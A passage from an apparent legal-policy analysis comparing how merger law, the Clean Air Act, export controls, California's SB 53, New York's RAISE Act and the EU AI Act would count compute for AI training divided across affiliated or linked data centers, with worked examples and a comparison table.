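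The court built on a 2018 ruling by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, about a merger between Ernst & Young and KPMG's Danish firm. Before the merger was approved, the Danish firm had given notice that it would leave the international KPMG network. The Court of Justice held that this did not break the rules, because it did not contribute to Ernst & Young gaining control. Clifford Chance's *EU General Court Upholds Canon's Gun Jumping Fine for “Warehousing” Transaction* (2022) notes that Canon and the Commission each relied on their own interpretation of that judgment. Canon's position was weaker than the Danish firm's because its March payment was an essential part of the purchase.

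The European theory doesn't require proof that a company meant to avoid the rules, but it makes it harder to tell which preparatory steps are lawful. In a memo quoted in DealLawyers.com's *Antitrust* (2022), the law firm Wilson Sonsini objects that the ruling extends the duty to file beyond the easily measured transfer of control. A company that wants to use an interim buyer can ask the Commission for permission in advance. Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues (2022), in *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million*, conclude that EU law doesn't allow a structure like Canon's without that permission.

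### A 40 percent shareholder with a veto

The two tests of control can produce opposite results for the same company. Suppose an AI developer owns 40 percent of the voting shares in a data center company, and several investment funds own the rest. The developer can veto the company's annual budget and has an exclusive ten-year contract for all of its computing capacity.

Under the HSR rules, the developer does not control the data center company, because it has less than 50 percent of the votes and no right to name half of the directors. The veto and the exclusive contract do not change this. The FTC (2009) agreed with a lawyer that a shareholder who could name two of five directors, and veto the choice of the fifth, still did not have control.

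Under the EU test, the developer very probably does have control. The Commission's guidance treats a veto over the budget as a sign of decisive influence, because a shareholder who can block the budget can force the others to take its wishes into account. A veto over dissolving the company or issuing new shares would be weaker evidence, since it mainly protects the value of a minority investment. The guidance also accepts that a major long-term supply contract can help to confer control when combined with a shareholding. Even without the veto, the developer might be able to win most votes. If owners of only 75 percent of the shares usually took part in shareholder meetings, its share of the votes cast would be

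40 ÷ 75 ≈ 53 percent.

(EPA's narrower test of control would find the veto relevant only if it let the developer dictate decisions about pollution.)

The American test misses fewer deals in merger review than this example suggests. Buying 40 percent of a corporation can require an HSR filing even if the buyer gains no control, because the threshold applies to the value of the shares. The agencies would learn about the developer's stake if it was worth more than $133.9 million. If the data center company were a partnership, the developer would not have to file, because a buyer of partnership interests files only if it gains control. A compute rule that added clusters together only under common control would have this gap for every kind of company, so a developer with a 40 percent stake in a data center company would have a separate compute total from that company.

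A company can usually apply a 50 percent test with a share register and a shareholders' agreement, which matters if the penalty for a wrong answer grows every day. But a developer can avoid the test by holding 49 percent and obtaining the rest of its power through contracts. A decisive influence test is harder to avoid this way, because the developer would have to give up the veto and the exclusive contract, which provide much of the stake's usefulness. However, the authority has to study the contracts to apply this test, and two officials might reach different conclusions.

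European courts have accepted this uncertainty about control but not about the size of a deal. In its 2024 Illumina/Grail ruling, the Court of Justice rejected the Commission's attempt to review a merger below the turnover thresholds at the request of national authorities that had no power to review it themselves. The court emphasized the "cardinal importance" of those thresholds for legal certainty, according to an article on Mondaq.

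Other American laws use tests between these two. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* explains that the Bank Holding Company Act treats 25 percent ownership as control and lets regulators find control below that. The Federal Reserve has added presumptions that combine stakes as low as 5 percent with other sources of power, including board seats and vetoes over a company's operations. The eCFR's definition of control for foreign investment reviews covers contracts and informal arrangements that let someone decide important matters, such as closing or moving a research facility. For data centers, a presumption that combined a moderate stake with a veto or an exclusive contract would cover the 40 percent shareholder and still give companies a clear test to apply.

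### Filing before closing

Competition authorities learn of most large deals from the parties, who must report them before closing, when a missing approval can still stop the purchase. In the EU, if companies complete a deal before it is approved, its legal validity depends on the Commission's later decision, so the buyer's lenders and lawyers have their own reasons to insist on a filing.

Under the HSR rules, the ultimate parent entity or a member of its group that it authorizes must file the notification, according to a copy of the rules on CustomsMobile. The parent is best placed to know what all its subsidiaries hold. A similar rule in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made a parent company report a cluster that it had divided between two subsidiaries.

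An officer, director or other responsible person must certify that the American filing is true, correct and complete. This gives someone with access to the group's records a personal reason to check them. The buyer and seller normally file separately, which lets the agencies compare their accounts. Canon and MS Holding filed in April 2016 for the exercise of the options, but Toshiba did not. The Justice Department complained that Toshiba had therefore failed to provide relevant information. In July, Canon and Toshiba amended the filings under protest to name Toshiba as the seller.

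The daily penalty makes delay expensive for a small company but much less so for a large one. At the 2019 maximum of $42,530 a day, a full year of delay would cost about $15.5 million. The $6.36 million that the Department sought from Canon was about 0.1 percent of the purchase price. The EU can impose far larger fines, up to 10 percent of a group's turnover (Malay Mail, 2022).

Large acquisitions are also hard to keep secret. On the day it paid Toshiba, Canon announced in a press release that it had agreed to make Toshiba's medical business its subsidiary. A developer that splits a training run between two data centers has no comparable reason to announce it.

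## How AI statutes and chip export rules count affiliates and successive training stages

The frontier AI laws in California and New York add up revenue across a corporate group, as merger law does with sales, but they don't add up the compute that related companies use. Both states measure compute for each model, as the EU does. US export rules for AI chips instead start from who receives or owns the chips, and since November 2026 one of them has also counted hardware across sites.

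### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) in September 2025. The act applies to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models (broadly trained models that can be adapted to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total counts the compute for the original training run and for any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies.

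Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations this year and uses 3 × 10²⁵ more on reinforcement learning next year. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the second stage makes it a frontier model. The count has no time limit, so delaying the second stage by another two years would not change the result.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law separately defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer with annual gross revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish a written framework for managing catastrophic risks, while smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a frontier developer that earns $30 million a year counts as large if its parent earns $2 billion.

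SB 53 defines affiliates by control, as the Sanders bill does, and sets no minimum ownership percentage. It is therefore unclear whether a developer that owns 40 percent of a data center company and can veto its budget is that company's affiliate.

SB 53 does not combine affiliates' compute. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started training, a frontier model and has used or intends to use more than 10²⁶ operations on it. If one subsidiary trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and its sister company then uses the same amount on reinforcement learning, the model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither subsidiary has used more than 10²⁶ on its own. California could argue that the parent company started the training and used the compute of both. That seems reasonable if the parent planned both stages, but the statute's wording doesn't settle it.

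The drafters had a good reason to measure the compute each developer used. Otherwise, a university group that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a downloadable frontier model would become a frontier developer. The drafters could still have closed the gap between sister companies by adding "together with its affiliates" to the compute test, since the law already defines "affiliate."

### New York's RAISE Act

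New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

New York's amended frontier AI law adds up affiliates' revenue instead of a developer's compute spending. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version covered developers who spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate. A company that spent $60 million on one frontier model and $50 million on another would have qualified. Under the amended law, which uses California's test, that company qualifies only if it and its affiliates had more than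 $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The new revenue test makes it harder for a company to escape the duties of a large developer by dividing its business among subsidiaries, and revenue is easier to check than compute costs because it appears in company accounts. However, a laboratory that has not started selling anything could spend billions of dollars on training and still avoid them.

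New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model. As in California, the word "person" makes it unclear who is responsible when two sister companies each do part of the training.

### Cumulative compute in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if "the cumulative amount of computation" used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, the company responsible for the model, must then assess and reduce risks such as losing control of it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold or of expecting that it will. A developer that plans its training in stages may therefore have to notify the Commission before the last stage begins.

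In July 2025, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on which training belongs to a single model. A model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run and includes all later work on the model by the provider or on the provider's behalf. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the original provider's changes never create a new model. A laboratory therefore can't restart the compute count by giving a later version a new name.

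An annex to the guidelines describes two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware-based approach uses the number of chips and how long they ran, so a developer that trained at several sites needs records from all of them. The architecture-based approach uses the model's structure and the amount of training data, which don't depend on the number of sites, so a regulator could use it to check a total even if some hardware records were missing.

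For an ordinary language model, researchers often estimate about six operations for each parameter and each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would take about

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is just below the threshold.

### When another company continues the training

Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines generally presume such a change if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

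Suppose company A trains and releases the model above, and an unrelated company B trains it on another 15 trillion tokens. B has used as much compute as A did, far more than a third, so B is presumed to be the provider of a new model. The total for that model is

(9 × 10²⁴) + (9 × 10²⁴) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act's threshold applies to all the computation used to train a model, whoever performed it. On the most natural reading, A's training therefore counts toward the total for B's model, and B must notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk.

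A remains responsible for its original model, which is below 10²⁵ FLOP. That model is still a general-purpose one, because the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* set the threshold for those at 10²³ FLOP, so A has the ordinary duties, such as complying with copyright law. If B had done the extra training on A's behalf, all of it would have counted toward A's model, and A would have had to notify the Commission.

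Orrick notes that a company that modifies a model has obligations only for the modification. This limit works well for training data documentation, since the company can describe the data it added without knowing what the original developer used. It is harder to apply to safety testing, because a dangerous ability may come from both companies' training.

The one-third rule leaves a gap for smaller modifications. If B adds only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it stays below 3 × 10²⁴, a third of A's compute, and is not presumed to be a provider. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, above the threshold for systemic risk, but A did not carry out the extra training. The Commission could still decide that B made a significant change, because the one-third criterion is only indicative. The criterion also doesn't take common ownership into account. If A and B were sister companies, the Commission could try to show that B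 was working on A's behalf, but it would need evidence of how the two divided the work.

If B can't be expected to know or estimate how much compute A used, the guidelines substitute one of the legal thresholds for that amount. For an original model without systemic risk, the threshold is 10²³ FLOP, so B would become a provider after using a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. That is roughly one-ninetieth of the limit based on A's real figure, so B has a good reason to ask A for it.

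California has no one-third rule. If companies A and B each used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the total would exceed the state's 10²⁶ threshold, but B could argue that it was not a frontier developer because it had not used that much compute itself. The EU's guidelines are clearer on this point, though they don't bind the courts. The EU AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could start using fines to enforce the duties on general-purpose models.

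### The diffusion rule's yearly allowance

American export controls on AI chips have also had to deal with buyers who could divide an order. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a license to export advanced chips to most of the world. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the rule created three new exceptions. One was an allowance for small orders, which let each recipient outside the restricted countries receive chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million per calendar year without a license. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the allowance was equal to

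26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s.

An allowance for each recipient gives buyers a reason to create more recipients. If ten subsidiaries each had their own allowance, a group could receive 17,000 H100s a year. Counting by calendar year also lets a buyer order 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 in January, much like the taxpayers in *Ratzlaf* who made gifts on December 31 and January 1. A rule that gave each corporate group one allowance over any 12 months would prevent both, but exporters would have to find out who owned their customers.

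The limits for large buyers took more account of the whole company. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that some companies could get a general authorization to build data centers in many countries, but could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside a list of allied countries and had to keep the share in any single country off the list below 7 percent. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have had up to 250,000 outside the allied countries, but would have had to spread that many across at least four countries. Opening a second site in the same country would not have raised the limit there.

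A different authorization allowed a company to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027, with a separate allocation for each country. A company's chips in two countries therefore counted toward different limits, even if it used them for the same training run.

Nobody knows how many buyers would have multiplied their allowances, because the rule was never enforced. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but did not formally do so until November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

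### The 50 percent affiliates rule

The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. A listed company could try to avoid this requirement by ordering through an unlisted subsidiary. On September 30, 2025, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restrictions to any entity in which listed parties own 50 percent or more, "individually or in aggregate", according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). The rule also covers subsidiaries of companies on a military end-user list and of some under Treasury sanctions.

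Kharon's *BIS 50 Percent Affiliates Rule FAQ*, from a company that sells ownership data, explains how to add the stakes. If one listed company owns 35 percent of company C and another owns 15 percent, C is restricted because listed parties own half of it. If C owns half of company D, D is restricted too. Multiplying the stakes would give the listed companies an economic share of only

50% × 50% = 25 percent

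of D, but the calculation starts again at each level, and C now counts as a restricted owner. American merger rules treat chains of control in a similar way.

Under merger law, two unrelated companies with 25 percent each would not normally control a third. The affiliates rule adds the two listed owners' stakes even if the owners are unrelated and not working together, because either might take the goods for itself. A compute rule could add stakes the same way for a data center owned by several AI developers, each with a stake too small for control.

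The rule is easier to apply than a general test of control, but a listed company that owns 49 percent of another company can hold a veto or appoint the managers without making that company restricted. The Bureau treats a significant minority stake as a warning sign that requires further checks. The rule also extends only from a listed owner to the companies it owns. If a listed company's parent is not itself listed, neither the parent nor its other subsidiaries become restricted through that relationship.

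An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how large the stake is. If it can't, it must get a license before shipping. Exporters therefore can't avoid the rule by not asking questions, and the burden of an unclear ownership structure falls on the companies making the deal.

The rule applied for less than six weeks. The United States suspended it from November 10, 2025 to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade agreement with China. Days before the suspension was due to end, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signaled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader agreement with China. The rule will return in January unless the government extends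 the suspension again or changes the rule.

While the rule is suspended, a transaction still probably violates export controls, according to the Bureau's guidance, if a subsidiary acts as an agent or shell company to obtain goods its listed parent couldn't buy. Like an anti-avoidance clause, this test requires the government to show what the subsidiary was doing for its parent, while the suspended rule requires only the ownership percentages.

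The suspension doesn't affect a separate restriction on advanced chips, which depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. According to Holland & Knight (2026), this restriction dates from November 2023, and the Bureau has confirmed that it still applies. It covers a company if either headquarters is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a license for these chips even if neither company is on a list.

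### Hardware at linked data centers

A company that couldn't buy chips could still rent them abroad. In 2009, the Bureau concluded that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another alert from Wiley. The November 2026 rule on cloud computing for Chinese and other restricted customers narrows that position. Its license requirement applies if the supplier of the chips knows that a data center will provide these customers with more than 12 million TPP. In H100s, the limit is

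12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

At 40 percent utilization, 758 H100s would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP.

Unlike the model thresholds, this limit applies to hardware at more than one site. Morrison Foerster explains that the 12 million TPP can be at a single data center or spread across "linked data centers". These are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, and a digital link can be enough. If a provider gives a Chinese company access to 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, neither site exceeds the limit alone, but together they provide about 12.7 million TPP.

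The definition depends on how the sites work together and sets no maximum distance or minimum network speed. It therefore suits distributed training better than a rule about neighboring buildings would, but some cases are uncertain. For example, two sites that train copies of one model share resources and regularly copy the results to each other, but they may not move jobs between them to balance workloads. If the definition requires all three, the provider could argue that the sites are not linked.

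It is also unclear how to count related customers. Suppose two subsidiaries of the same Chinese parent each use 500 H100s at one data center. Each uses about 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but together they use 15.8 million. Wiley describes the threshold as computing power supplied to "an entity", which could mean a separate limit for each subsidiary. Morrison Foerster refers to "companies", which could mean one total for all restricted customers. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies ask how the aggregation works.

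Morrison Foerster also advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute they provide to restricted customers from the rest. A provider could avoid having its sites counted together by ending the network arrangement between them. This could serve the rule's purpose, because a customer would lose the connection needed to train one model across the sites. It would matter less to a customer whose work could run independently at each site.

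The linked-site test does not help when two unconnected providers each supply 500 H100s to the same customer. Finding the customer's total of 1,000 would require the combined customer records that Seferis and Fist propose.

The test also doesn't cover purely domestic computing. Suppose an American company owns 60,000 H100s in each of two US cities, connects the two sites with fast fiber and rents the chips to American developers. It exports nothing and doesn't train a model itself, so it has no duty under the export rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act's compute threshold. A developer that uses the chips may have to report a large model, and its compute total would include training at both sites. But these laws don't require anyone to report that the 120,000 chips exist or that they can work together.

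## The same divided training operation under each rule

The rules on cash, air pollution, mergers and AI clusters can give different results for the same hardware. The invented example below uses one size limit throughout, so any difference in the results comes from the link each rule requires between sites.

### Four sites and one model

Suppose a developer trains one model at four sites, each with 40,000 H100s. A legal duty applies to any cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the threshold in Executive Order 14110.

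- Sites A and B are next to each other, and the developer owns both.
- Site C is 60 km away and belongs to the developer's wholly owned subsidiary.
- Site D is in another state and belongs to a data center company. The developer has 40 percent of that company's votes, a veto over its annual budget and an exclusive contract for all its computing capacity. Several investment funds hold the other votes.

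Fiber lines connect the sites, which exchange results throughout the run. Each site has a capacity of

40,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The possible totals are therefore

A + B ≈ 0.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

A + B + C ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s

A + B + C + D ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

The duty applies only if a rule counts at least three of the four sites together. At 40 percent utilization, one site would need 73 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. All four together would need about 18 days if the distance between them caused no delay.

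Some of the real texts have much lower limits. Each site would draw about 40 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, so the Sanders bill's 20 MW test could cover each one alone. The MIRI treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would also cover each site alone.

### Rules based on location

A single-building rule like the one in the executive order doesn't combine any of the sites, so the developer has four clusters of 0.4 × 10²⁰ and no duty. A regulator might argue that A and B are one data center, but that would bring the total to only 0.8 × 10²⁰. Ansari notes that most proposals for monitoring and enforcement assume that frontier training takes place in central, identifiable data centers, and a single-building rule assumes this too.

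A rule that requires both proximity and common control, like the Clean Air Act test, counts A and B together. It excludes C, which has the same owner but is too far away. The combined total of 0.8 × 10²⁰ is still below the threshold.

The result for C depends on how the regulator interprets "adjacent". Sixty kilometers is about 37 miles, and EPA once advised that a mine and a plant 35 to 40 miles apart could be one source because a pipeline linked them. If a regulator treated the fiber line like that pipeline, it would count C together with A and B, and the duty would apply at 1.2 × 10²⁰. Under EPA's current interpretation, C would be counted separately.

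### A 50 percent ownership rule

A rule based on the American merger tests ignores distance and adds A, B and C together. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁰, so the duty applies. C would count in full even if the developer owned only half of the subsidiary. If the developer owned 49 percent and couldn't name half of the directors, C would not count, and the total would fall back to 0.8 × 10²⁰.

D is outside this rule because the developer has only 40 percent of the votes. Contracts rarely change the result. In 1984, a lawyer wrote to the FTC to confirm its staff's view that a client did not control a company under the rules, even though he owned 20 percent of it and was its chief executive. An agreement let him direct the company's operations without interference from its board, although he needed approval for large loans and capital spending.

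In the letter, the staff also recognized an exception, which is that the FTC might treat a sufficiently complex set of contracts as a right to appoint a majority of the board. The developer's budget veto and computing contract probably wouldn't qualify, because they don't concern the choice of directors.

### Decisive influence, and how much of D to count

Under the EU's test of decisive influence, the developer's budget veto and exclusive contract very probably give it control of D's owner. In its notice on merger jurisdiction, the European Commission (2021) explains that a single veto over strategic decisions can be enough, even if the shareholder never uses it. A veto over the company's choice of technology might also be enough, because the Commission considers how important the technology is to the particular business.

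The American rules on foreign investment are at least as broad. In eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, one example has a foreign company controlling an American business after buying 9 percent of it and getting vetoes over important matters, such as the dismissal of senior executives. Another foreign company buys 13 percent and can appoint one of seven directors, but it has no such veto and does not control the business. If a compute rule used this test, the developer's budget veto would matter more than the exact size of its stake.

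EPA has changed its view of what counts as control. An early proposal suggested that a 10 percent voting interest or a veto over major pollution controls might be enough. Under the 2018 Meadowbrook letter, influence alone, such as a large customer has over its supplier, is no longer enough.

If D counts in full, the total is 1.6 × 10²⁰. But EU law has a separate and narrower test for adding up a group's turnover, because companies and officials need to be able to check the figures easily. When two companies jointly control a third under a shareholders' agreement, the European Commission normally attributes half of its turnover to each. If one of the investment funds also had a veto over the budget, this method would count half of D:

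1.2 × 10²⁰ + 0.2 × 10²⁰ = 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

If the developer were the only shareholder with a veto, the turnover test would usually leave D out altogether. The developer could therefore have less compute counted than if another shareholder also had a veto.

None of these methods changes the outcome here, since A, B and C already exceed the limit. They would matter if the developer had never built C. Counting D in full would then give 1.2 × 10²⁰, and the duty would apply. Counting half of D would give the developer 100,000 chips, about 1,100 short of the limit.

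Dividing a company's sales between two owners avoids counting the same sales twice. This division makes less sense for D, because the exclusive contract lets the developer use all 40,000 chips. A compute rule that borrows the EU's test of control would need its own rule on how much compute to count.

### Joint function and network links

A joint-function rule, like the shared-work link in the MIRI treaty, counts all four sites together because they train one model. The total is 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and the developer's 40 percent stake in D's owner does not affect it.

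A network rule often gives the same result, but it depends on the lines between the sites rather than the work they do. Suppose the rule uses the 300 Gbit/s limit from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 proposal. If D's only fast line runs to C, and C has a fast line to A, all four sites are connected because indirect links count, provided the lines qualify as data center networking.

Now suppose the line between A and C carries only 200 Gbit/s. Under the proposed speed limit, the four sites would count as two groups of 0.8 × 10²⁰ each, and neither would trigger a duty. A rule with the executive order's limit of 100 Gbit/s, but without its single-building condition, would still count all four together. The developer could be training the same model in either case. Developers have already trained models over the internet, so even a limit of 100 Gbit/s could miss a divided run.

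The joint-function rule avoids this problem but creates a timing problem. The four sites share no work until training begins, so if the rule counts only work in progress, the regulator learns about the cluster after the run has started. The rule could instead count sites that are set up to work together, but it would then include some that never do.

It can also miss sites. Rahman and Tajdari point out that finding a run divided among cloud providers depends on each provider recognizing training on its own machines. If D's operator failed to recognize its share as training, the regulator would count 1.2 × 10²⁰, which is still enough to meet the threshold. If the subsidiary made the same mistake at C, the total would be 0.8 × 10²⁰, which is below it.

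### A purpose rule

The result under an anti-avoidance clause depends on why the developer divided the hardware. If a board paper recommends four sites of 40,000 chips because a single site of 160,000 would have to be reported, the regulator could disregard the division and count 1.6 × 10²⁰. If the paper instead shows that the local grid could supply only 80 MW, enough for sites A and B, the clause has no effect on C or D.

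The developer might also have had different reasons for different sites. It could have built C because of the grid, then put D into a separate company to keep it out of the count. A regulator could fairly disregard D's ownership, but not C's location. The anti-avoidance clause would then raise the total from 1.2 to 1.6 × 10²⁰ if it were added to a 50 percent ownership rule. It would not change the total under a single-building rule, because D would be a separate building whoever owned it. An anti-avoidance clause needs another rule to define what obligations the developer would have had without the arrangement.

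The table gives the results for the original facts. Totals are in units of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, so the duty applies above 1.0.

| Rule | Link required | Sites joined | Total | Evidence needed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single building | Same data center | None | 0.4 each | Addresses and building plans | Misses every run divided among buildings |
| Proximity and control | Neighboring sites with a common controller | A and B | 0.8 | Maps and ownership records | Misses distant sites |
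| 50 percent ownership | Half the votes, or the right to name half the directors | A, B and C | 1.2 | Share registers and shareholders' agreements | Misses rented and minority-owned sites; joins unrelated work |
| Decisive influence | Power to decide or block strategic decisions | A, B, C and D | 1.6 if D counts in full | Contracts, veto rights and voting patterns | Officials may disagree about control; joins unrelated work |
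| Network | Lines above a set speed | All four if every line is fast enough | Up to 1.6 | Network equipment and line capacity | Misses training over slower lines; joins unrelated work |
| Joint function | Work on the same model | A, B, C and D | 1.6 | Records of what the chips did | Misses training that operators don't recognize |
| Purpose | Division meant to avoid the duty | Depends on the motive | Up to 1.6 | Internal documents and timing | Misses runs divided for ordinary reasons |

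### One owner with unrelated jobs

Changing what the sites do shows which rules cover too much. Suppose site A runs a chatbot, B forecasts the weather and C trains a small model for a hospital. The developer still owns all three, but no work passes between them.

The 50 percent rule still gives a total of 1.2 × 10²⁰, so the duty applies. A decisive influence rule would lead to the same result, and would also count D's chips whatever they were doing. Under a joint-function rule, the developer has separate clusters of 0.4 × 10²⁰ each, so the duty doesn't apply.

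Whether it is a mistake to count A, B and C together under the ownership rule depends on the purpose of the duty. If the government wants to know who could start a very large training run, they should be counted together as long as the developer could reassign the chips and the network connections between them are good enough for such a run. If the duty is to test a dangerous model, there is no such model to test. Merger law allows unrelated activities to be counted together. For example, the European Commission applies its two-year rule to deals between the same parties even if they concern different industries.

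The Clean Air Act rules exclude some unrelated activities by counting facilities together only if they belong to the same industrial grouping. That condition would help little with compute, because a weather forecaster and an AI laboratory may both rent chips from companies in the same data processing business. A compute rule would need narrower categories based on what the chips are used for.

### A landlord with rival tenants

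Now suppose three rival developers each keep 40,000 H100s in the same building. The landlord supplies the space, power and cooling, and has no say in what the tenants train. The building's total computing capacity is 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

A rule based only on the building would treat the three rival tenants as one cluster. The executive order also required data center networking of more than 100 Gbit/s, so tenants with separate networks would count as three clusters, each below the limit. They would count as one cluster if the landlord's shared network connected them at that speed, even if they never exchanged data through it.

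Under an ownership rule, the result depends on whether the rule applies to the owner of the building or the owner of the chips. The FTC's rules attribute shares to their beneficial owner, even if a stockbroker's name is on the register. Similarly, a compute rule could attribute the chips to the tenants who pay for and use them. Each tenant would then have 0.4 × 10²⁰.

If the landlord had to report, it would need to know about hardware it doesn't run. EPA described a similar problem in its Meadowbrook letter. To find out whether a new project needs a permit, a company may have to add up the increases and decreases in emissions across the whole source over five years. EPA doubted that a company could identify these changes in a part of the source that another company controlled. A landlord would face the same difficulty whenever a tenant replaced its chips.

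Investment companies can cause a less visible version of the problem. Suppose one manages three funds, and each fund owns most of a different data center business. The three businesses compete with each other and have 40,000 H100s each. Under the EU's turnover rules, the European Commission may attribute all three to the investment company if the company can exercise the funds' voting rights. A compute rule that copied this approach would count them as one cluster of 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, even if they had never worked together.

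### Universities with one training run

Suppose instead that four independent universities own the four sites and train one model together. (Few universities could afford 40,000 H100s, but under the MIRI treaty's limit the same question would arise for two laboratories with ten each.)

The joint-function rule again gives a total of 1.6 × 10²⁰. The ownership and influence rules give four separate totals of 0.4 × 10²⁰, and the proximity rule doesn't combine A and B because they now have different owners. The universities have no common controller, but the model they train could be just as capable as the developer's. If the duty concerns the model's abilities, the sites' compute should be added together. A regulator might still want lighter duties for academic research, which it could provide through an exemption while counting the sites together.

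The universities might create a joint organization to run the sites, but this would not necessarily give them a common controller. In an older version of its rules, the FTC gives the example of a university and a foundation that both control a hospital because they each receive half of its surplus. Four universities with a quarter each, however, would not reach 50 percent. The European Commission finds no joint control where three shareholders each have a third of the votes and decide by simple majority, since any two can outvote the third.

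The foreign investment rules can count independent owners together. In one example from the eCFR, five unrelated foreign investors together own half of an American company. They control it if they financed their investment together and vote as a bloc, but not if they have no arrangement to act together. A compute rule could treat an agreement to train one model as such an arrangement. The universities would count together for that project and could remain separate for everything else.

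Someone would still have to report the total. Each university knows the size of its own site, but the duty to report depends on the combined size of all four. The rule could require the members to name one party to report the total, or require each member to report the whole project.

### What each law protects against

The rules disagree about the four sites partly because they protect against different harms. The Clean Air Act limits pollution that people breathe near its source, so distance affects the harm. If the developer moves C's generators 60 km away, the residents near A breathe less of their exhaust. EPA also has a reason to avoid combining sites too readily. It explained in the Meadowbrook letter that the permit programs aren't meant to bring in as many sources as possible.

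EPA's test reflects the same concern with pollution, because it defines control as the power to dictate decisions about emissions. A version for compute would define it as the power to dictate decisions about chips. D might then count even under EPA's narrow test, because the exclusive contract may let the developer decide what all 40,000 chips train. If the developer could object to the budget but had no say over the training jobs, it would only be influencing D's owner.

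After a merger, one owner controls decisions that separate companies used to make. A subsidiary can follow its parent's instructions from any distance, so C belongs with A and B. The European Commission says its turnover calculation aims to capture all the economic resources that a deal combines, whether a company uses them directly or through others. The calculation takes account of where customers are, because that is where companies compete. This approach works well for finding one developer's hardware, but the universities can train a model together while staying independent. Their project might not count as a merger, since EU merger review generally excludes new joint ventures that only do research for their parents.

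The foreign investment rules treat small stakes as control because a foreign owner might be able to harm national security by influencing only one decision, such as who gets access to sensitive technology. A veto is a stronger reason to include D if a compute duty has a similar aim than if the duty is meant only to measure how many chips a developer uses.

Cash reports show investigators who moved money, so banks add up transactions made by or for the same person, however far apart the branches are. Applied to the four sites, this rule would add up the compute used on behalf of the same developer. A reporting company that knew about all four sites would count 1.6 × 10²⁰. D's operator knows only about D, so it would count 0.4 × 10²⁰, much like a bank that receives one of several deposits.

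The ban on structuring depends on purpose because a person who deliberately prevents a report deprives investigators of a paper trail. Purpose matters less to the danger from a trained model. A developer that spread its chips over four sites because of grid limits would have just as capable a model as one that did so to avoid the duty, because the same amount of computing went into both. The difference in motive may justify punishing the second developer more severely.

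A trained model depends on the combined computation, wherever it takes place and whoever owns the chips. Distance matters only if it slows the exchange of results, and ownership matters because it often indicates who can use the chips together. For a duty about training, joint function is therefore the rule closest to the source of the risk. For a duty about electricity prices or noise, A and B should be counted together even if they trained different models, and D would be irrelevant to people living near A and B.

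## What cluster attestation can prove for an aggregation rule

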